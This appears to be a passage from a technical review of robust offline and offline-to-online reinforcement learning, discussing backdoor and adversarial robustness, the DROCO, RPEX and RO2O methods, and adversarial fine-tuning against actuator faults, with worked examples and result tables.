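Weng and colleagues found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that making a network more robust to adversarial examples made it more vulnerable to backdoors. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in some training images so that the network later misclassifies any image with that pattern. One plausible explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to rely on features that small changes cannot erase, and a conspicuous pattern is such a feature.

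This result probably has little bearing on random corruption in offline reinforcement learning, because random corruption has no consistent pattern. It could matter for deliberate tampering. An attacker might alter the actions in every record where one sensor has an unusual reading, then produce that reading at deployment to trigger the altered behaviour. Smoothing over a small neighbourhood would not remove the trigger if it changed the observation by much more than the neighbourhood's size.

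*How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal et al., 2021) identifies fitting noisy labels as one cause of adversarial vulnerability, and this is the finding most likely to transfer to offline reinforcement learning. A network that memorises a wrong label gives the wrong answer in a small region around that example, and an attacker can push a nearby input into that region. A policy that memorises false actions would have similar regions. If 30% of actions are false and an attacker can reach the neighbourhoods of five independent records, the chance that at least one record has a false action is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. With ten records it is 97%.

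The argument applies most directly to behaviour cloning and the Decision Transformer, which use recorded actions as labels. By this argument, a defence that stops the policy from memorising false actions, such as Gaussian weighting, should also remove some weak points that an attacker could exploit at deployment. This might partly explain why RDT was steadier than DT under perturbed observations. Sanyal and colleagues also found that removing noisy labels was not enough to make a classifier robust, so a policy trained on perfectly repaired data may still need smoothing.

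## What has been built for disturbances in both training and deployment?

No published method seems to target corrupted training data and perturbed observations together. Xu and colleagues tested the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) against both, but they designed it for corrupted data alone. Research on the two problems remains largely separate. In their RobustRLlib library, Chen and colleagues list one intended disturbance for each of eight robust offline methods, and all eight disturbances are changes at deployment.

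The closest method is DROCO, which is trained partly on data from a robot that moves differently and then deployed on a target robot that may itself change. In theory, a single component protects it in both phases, but in the experiments the Huber loss seems to matter at least as much. Other researchers have added a period of online training, either with corrupted data or with faulty actuators.

### Learning from a robot that moves differently

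*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by a shortage of data. A company might have few recordings of its real robot (the "target domain") but plenty from an imperfect simulator (the "source domain"). States, actions and rewards work the same way in both, but the same action can lead to different next states. Once the robot is in use, its parts wear out and its movements change again.

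For a learner that will control the target robot, a source record resembles one with corrupted dynamics, because the state and action are right but the next state is wrong. This problem is easier than dynamics corruption in that the learner knows which dataset each record came from, but harder in that the error is systematic and can affect every source record instead of 30% of them.

To see how fragile such policies are, Qiao and colleagues trained one for a hopper with IGDF, an existing method that keeps the source records most similar to the target data. The source hopper had an almost locked thigh joint and a foot that could turn 18 degrees either way instead of 45. At deployment, they restricted the target hopper's joints at three levels of severity. The table shows how much of its original score the policy lost.

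| Target data used in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 17.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |
| A tenth of it | 56.2% | 77.3% | 86.5% |

Qiao and colleagues suggest that with little target data, the policy overfits to the movements in those data. Corrupted data could plausibly have a similar effect, because they also give the learner less reliable information about how the robot moves. If so, corruption would make a policy less robust at deployment even when it scored acceptably in a clean environment.

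### One radius for both phases

DROCO's main idea is a new way to compute Bellman targets. Let V(s) be the highest Q-value among the actions that the dataset contains in state s. The Bellman target is

- r + γ V(s′) for a target record, as usual
- r + γ min V(s̄) for a source record, where the minimum is over all states s̄ within a distance ε of s′.

Suppose a source record ends with the hopper leaning 0.05 radians, and ε is 0.05. The learner uses the lowest estimated value among all leans from 0 to 0.10 radians. If that value is 280, the Bellman target is 3 + 0.99 × 280, or about 280, instead of 300.

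Qiao and colleagues prove a guarantee for each phase. Both guarantees hold only if ε is large enough that the search around the source record's next state covers every next state the target robot could have reached.

The training guarantee is that the learned value never exceeds the true value of the best policy that uses only actions found in the data, and falls below it by at most 2γεK/(1 − γ), where K is the most that a Q-value can change per unit of distance. In the hopper example, V falls by 20 over a distance of 0.05, so εK is at least 20 and the permitted underestimate is at least 3,960, which makes the bound useless for values of around 300. The underestimate can also be large in practice, because subtracting 20 at every step adds up to 0.99 × 20 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,980.

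At deployment, the policy is guaranteed to earn at least its learned value if the environment changes by no more than c, which is what remains of ε after subtracting the difference between the two robots. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the target hopper would have leaned 0.08 where the source hopper leaned 0.05. The difference is 0.03, so c is 0.02. Raising ε to 0.08 would increase c to 0.05, but it would also lower the learned values and therefore the return that the theorem guarantees. Qiao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, since a larger ε improves robustness at deployment but makes the policy too conservative in the unchanged environment.

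The proofs have a gap because they measure a change in dynamics by the average distance the next states move (the Wasserstein distance), while the Bellman target searches only within a fixed distance. A fault that moves the next state by 2ε half the time, and not at all otherwise, moves it by ε on average. If the hopper falls at 2ε, the search misses the fall. The deployment guarantee holds if ε and c limit the largest movement instead of the average.

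### How DROCO works in practice

Searching a fixed radius would be too pessimistic when the two robots differ a lot. DROCO instead trains seven models of the target robot's dynamics on the target data. For each source record, every model predicts where the target robot would have ended up, and DROCO takes the lowest value among the seven predictions, V_min. The Bellman target becomes

r + γ [V(s′) − β (V(s′) − V_min)]

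where β controls the strength of the penalty. If V(s′) is 300 and V_min is 260, a β of 1 gives 3 + 0.99 × 260, or about 260, and a β of 0.1 gives about 296.

With β = 1, V(s′) cancels out, so the recorded next state has no effect on the target. In that case, DROCO replaces a suspect entry with a cautious prediction, much as RDT and ADG replace entries they flag as corrupted. With β = 0.1, the recorded next state keeps 90% of its influence.

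DROCO also applies the Huber loss to source records, while target records keep the squared loss. The policy comes from IQL's weighted imitation.

Qiao and colleagues chose β and the Huber threshold separately for each of 32 combinations of source and target data, and used a β of 0.1 for half of the combinations. The guarantees assume the full penalty, so they do not apply to agents trained with that value. The number of dynamics models made little difference, with average scores between 73.2 and 74.7 for three, five, seven or nine models.

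### How well did DROCO do?

The main experiments use four simulated robots, with a tenth of the usual data from each target robot and about a million source records. The source robots have either restricted joints or altered body parts. In the unchanged target environment, DROCO averaged 69.1 over the 16 datasets with restricted joints, and the next best method, OTDF, averaged 60.6. With altered body parts, DROCO averaged 72.9 and OTDF 64.1. DROCO was best on 9 of the 16 datasets in each group.

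Qiao and colleagues then changed the target robot at deployment. These are the losses on HalfCheetah after training with expert data from a source robot with a restricted joint:

| Change at deployment | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted joint (easy) | 19.3% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Altered body (easy) | 42.1% | 62.4% | 78.9% |
| Worst next state within 0.2 | 37.9% | 73.6% | 84.0% |

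DROCO's advantage also holds in absolute scores. Under the last attack, it fell from 67.4 to about 42, while OTDF fell from 79.6 to about 21.

That attack adapts RORL's minimum-Q attack to change the robot's actual state rather than its observation. The attacker picks the nearby state s̄ with the lowest Q(s̄, π(s̄)), which treats the robot as really being in s̄. The policy therefore observes its state correctly, but that state is worse than the one it should have reached.

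Some of DROCO's protection might still carry over to perturbed observations. A small observation error usually leads to slightly wrong torques and therefore a slightly different next state. A hopper trained to value upright postures over ones near the limit of 0.2 radians has more room for such mistakes. But DROCO does not limit how sharply the policy's action changes with its observation, so a small sensor error could still cause a large mistake. Qiao and colleagues did not test this.

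### One component or several?

According to the theory, both kinds of robustness come from taking the minimum over nearby next states, but the ablations suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

Setting β to 1 for every dataset slightly lowered scores in the unchanged environment and only marginally improved robustness at deployment. This was a tenfold increase in the penalty for two of the three datasets tested, where β was usually 0.1. Replacing the Huber loss with a squared loss weakened robustness against every type of deployment change.

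This is some of the best evidence that a defence against bad training data can help at deployment, because RIQL uses the same loss to withstand corrupted records. But as in the comparison between RDT and the Decision Transformer, the version with the defence may simply have learned the task better from flawed data. A test without mismatched source data would separate the two explanations.

There is also no deployment test with β = 0, which would remove the penalty and show how much of the robustness comes from the Huber loss and weighted imitation.

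DROCO may also have benefited from training on all the source records, whereas IGDF and OTDF discard those that least resemble the target data. A record of a robot with a stiff joint is misleading for a healthy robot, but it becomes informative if the healthy robot's joint later fails. Qiao and colleagues similarly suggest that DROCO coped less well with altered bodies because its source data contained only restricted joints.

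DROCO was not especially robust to corrupted states. In a further test, Qiao and colleagues applied the RIQL benchmark's usual random corruption to the source states and left the target data clean. The first column below gives the average score on the same eight datasets in the main experiments.

| Method | True states | False states | Loss | False states, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
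| IQL | 52.5 | 31.8 | 39% | 36.0 |
| IGDF | 49.9 | 28.9 | 42% | 34.6 |
| OTDF | 70.4 | 35.6 | 49% | 41.4 |
| DROCO | 74.4 | 41.7 | 44% | 48.7 |

DROCO scored highest with false states, but only because it started with the highest score. It lost a larger share of its score than plain IQL did. This fits the method's design, since its penalty corrects the state at the end of a record but not the one at the start.

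Random rewards did much less harm, lowering DROCO's average from 74.4 to 70.9. But these rewards ranged only from −1 to 1, while the RIQL benchmark uses −30 to 30.

### Corrupted data before and during fine-tuning

*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* tests its method, RPEX, with corrupted data in both offline training and online fine-tuning. The corruption rate is 0.3 for the offline data and 0.5 for the online data, with a scale of 1 for both. The online data become corrupted only when the agent stores them, so its sensors and actuators work properly throughout.

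The paper reports that corruption gives the policy a heavy-tailed action distribution, meaning it occasionally picks an action far from its usual ones. The measure is excess kurtosis, E[((X − μ)/σ)⁴] − 3, which is 0 for a normal distribution. If a torque has a standard deviation of 0.05 in 99% of cases and 0.5 in the other 1%, its excess kurtosis is about 73. On Hopper, an IQL policy trained on clean data had an excess kurtosis of about 0.3, and policies trained on corrupted data had much higher values.

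RIQL's policy had heavier tails than IQL's, even though RIQL makes the value estimates less extreme. The heavier tails don't affect the usual benchmark, where the policy always takes its most likely action, but they matter in online training, where it explores by sampling. When RIQL simply continued training online, its average score fell from 58.4 to 54.9. A defence that works well in one phase can therefore cause problems in the next.

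RPEX builds on an earlier method, PEX, which freezes the offline policy and trains a second one beside it. At each step, both policies propose an action, and PEX picks between them with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is a temperature. RPEX adds an inverse-probability term to each weight:

exp(Q/α) + κ · (Q − V)/π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability density that the proposing policy gives to the action, κ is 0.1 in the main experiments, and the fraction has limits of −10,000 and 100. A bad action has a negative Q − V, and dividing by a small density makes the penalty larger. The rule thus mainly suppresses actions that are both bad and rare, which are typical of a heavy tail.

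Suppose two proposals have exponential terms of 7.4 and 2.7. PEX would pick the second 27% of the time. If the second proposal's Q − V is −0.5 and its density is 0.02, RPEX subtracts 2.5 from its weight, which lowers the probability to about 3%.

With a density of 0.01, the same formula gives a weight of −2.3, which cannot be a probability. This happens because the derivation moves the penalty from inside the exponential to outside it without justification. Keeping the penalty inside would always give valid probabilities.

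The table shows average scores over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper for the versions that start from RIQL.

| Corrupted entry | Before fine-tuning | RIQL | RIQL with PEX | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Actions | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
| Rewards | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Next states | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Average | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

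The versions that start from IQL follow the same order, with averages of 50.3 for IQL, 53.5 with PEX and 59.1 with RPEX's weighting.

False states were again the hardest case. RPEX did far better than the alternatives, but it performed slightly worse after a million steps of fine-tuning than before. The inverse-probability term does not account for all of its lead, because RPEX also used a different rule for learning the policy when states were corrupted. The paper's explanation is partly that false observations cause poor actions during exploration. In its protocol, however, the agent acts on true observations, so false states can influence its actions only through what it has learned from them.

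*Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) extends the other family of defences to online fine-tuning. Its method, RO2O, combines the same three losses as RORL, and its theoretical analysis resembles RORL's, in which false records reduce uncertainty as much as true ones do.

### Practising with faulty actuators

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, disturb the robot's actions instead of its training data or sensor readings. They first train a policy on clean expert data with TD3+BC, then fine-tune it online for a million steps while simulated faults scale the robot's torques up or down, by up to 30% on Hopper and HalfCheetah and 50% on Ant, a four-legged robot. An evolutionary search finds the combinations of faults that most harm the offline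 policy.

The table gives normalised scores without faults and under newly generated adversarial faults.

| Training | Hopper: none / adversarial | HalfCheetah: none / adversarial | Ant: none / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| Online from scratch, adversarial faults | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |
| Fine-tuned, no faults | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
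| Fine-tuned, random faults | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
| Fine-tuned, adversarial faults | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

Training with adversarial faults protected best against them on every robot, but on Hopper it lowered the fault-free score by 27 points. Ayabe and colleagues reduced this loss by making faults more frequent when the policy was improving and less frequent when it was getting worse. After three million steps, this version scored 97.5 on Hopper without faults and 81.5 with them. A schedule that raised the frequency steadily, regardless of the policy's progress, scored 76.5 without faults and 79.1 with them.

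Ayabe and colleagues argue that clean offline data cannot generally supply this kind of robustness. Suppose a hopper's actuator delivers only 70% of the commanded torque. To get a torque of 0.5 in a given posture, the policy has to command 0.71. The dataset contains no examples of weak actuators, so training does not teach the policy to command more. A conservative method also keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, which may not include 0.71 in that posture. They make an exception for datasets that already cover the actions needed to compensate.

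The experiments suggest that the missing experience matters more than the conservatism. Keeping TD3+BC's imitation penalty during fine-tuning slowed the policy's improvement but left it only slightly worse in the end. The penalty was probably weaker than in offline training, though, because much of the data it pulled the policy towards came from the fine-tuning itself.

The argument does not apply to perturbed observations. If a sensor reports a lean of 0.08 when the true lean is 0.05, the right torque is still the one for 0.05, and the dataset may well contain it. The policy has to avoid overreacting to the error but does not have to learn a new action. Ayabe and colleagues therefore regard smoothing against sensor noise as compatible with conservative offline training.

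Their fine-tuning also shows that a mismatched record is not always harmful. The agent stores the torque it requested, along with the reward and next state that the faulty torque produced. This is action corruption under the usual definition, because the robot did not carry out the recorded action. Such a record would mislead a learner preparing for a healthy robot, but it correctly shows what happens after each request on a robot with the same fault.
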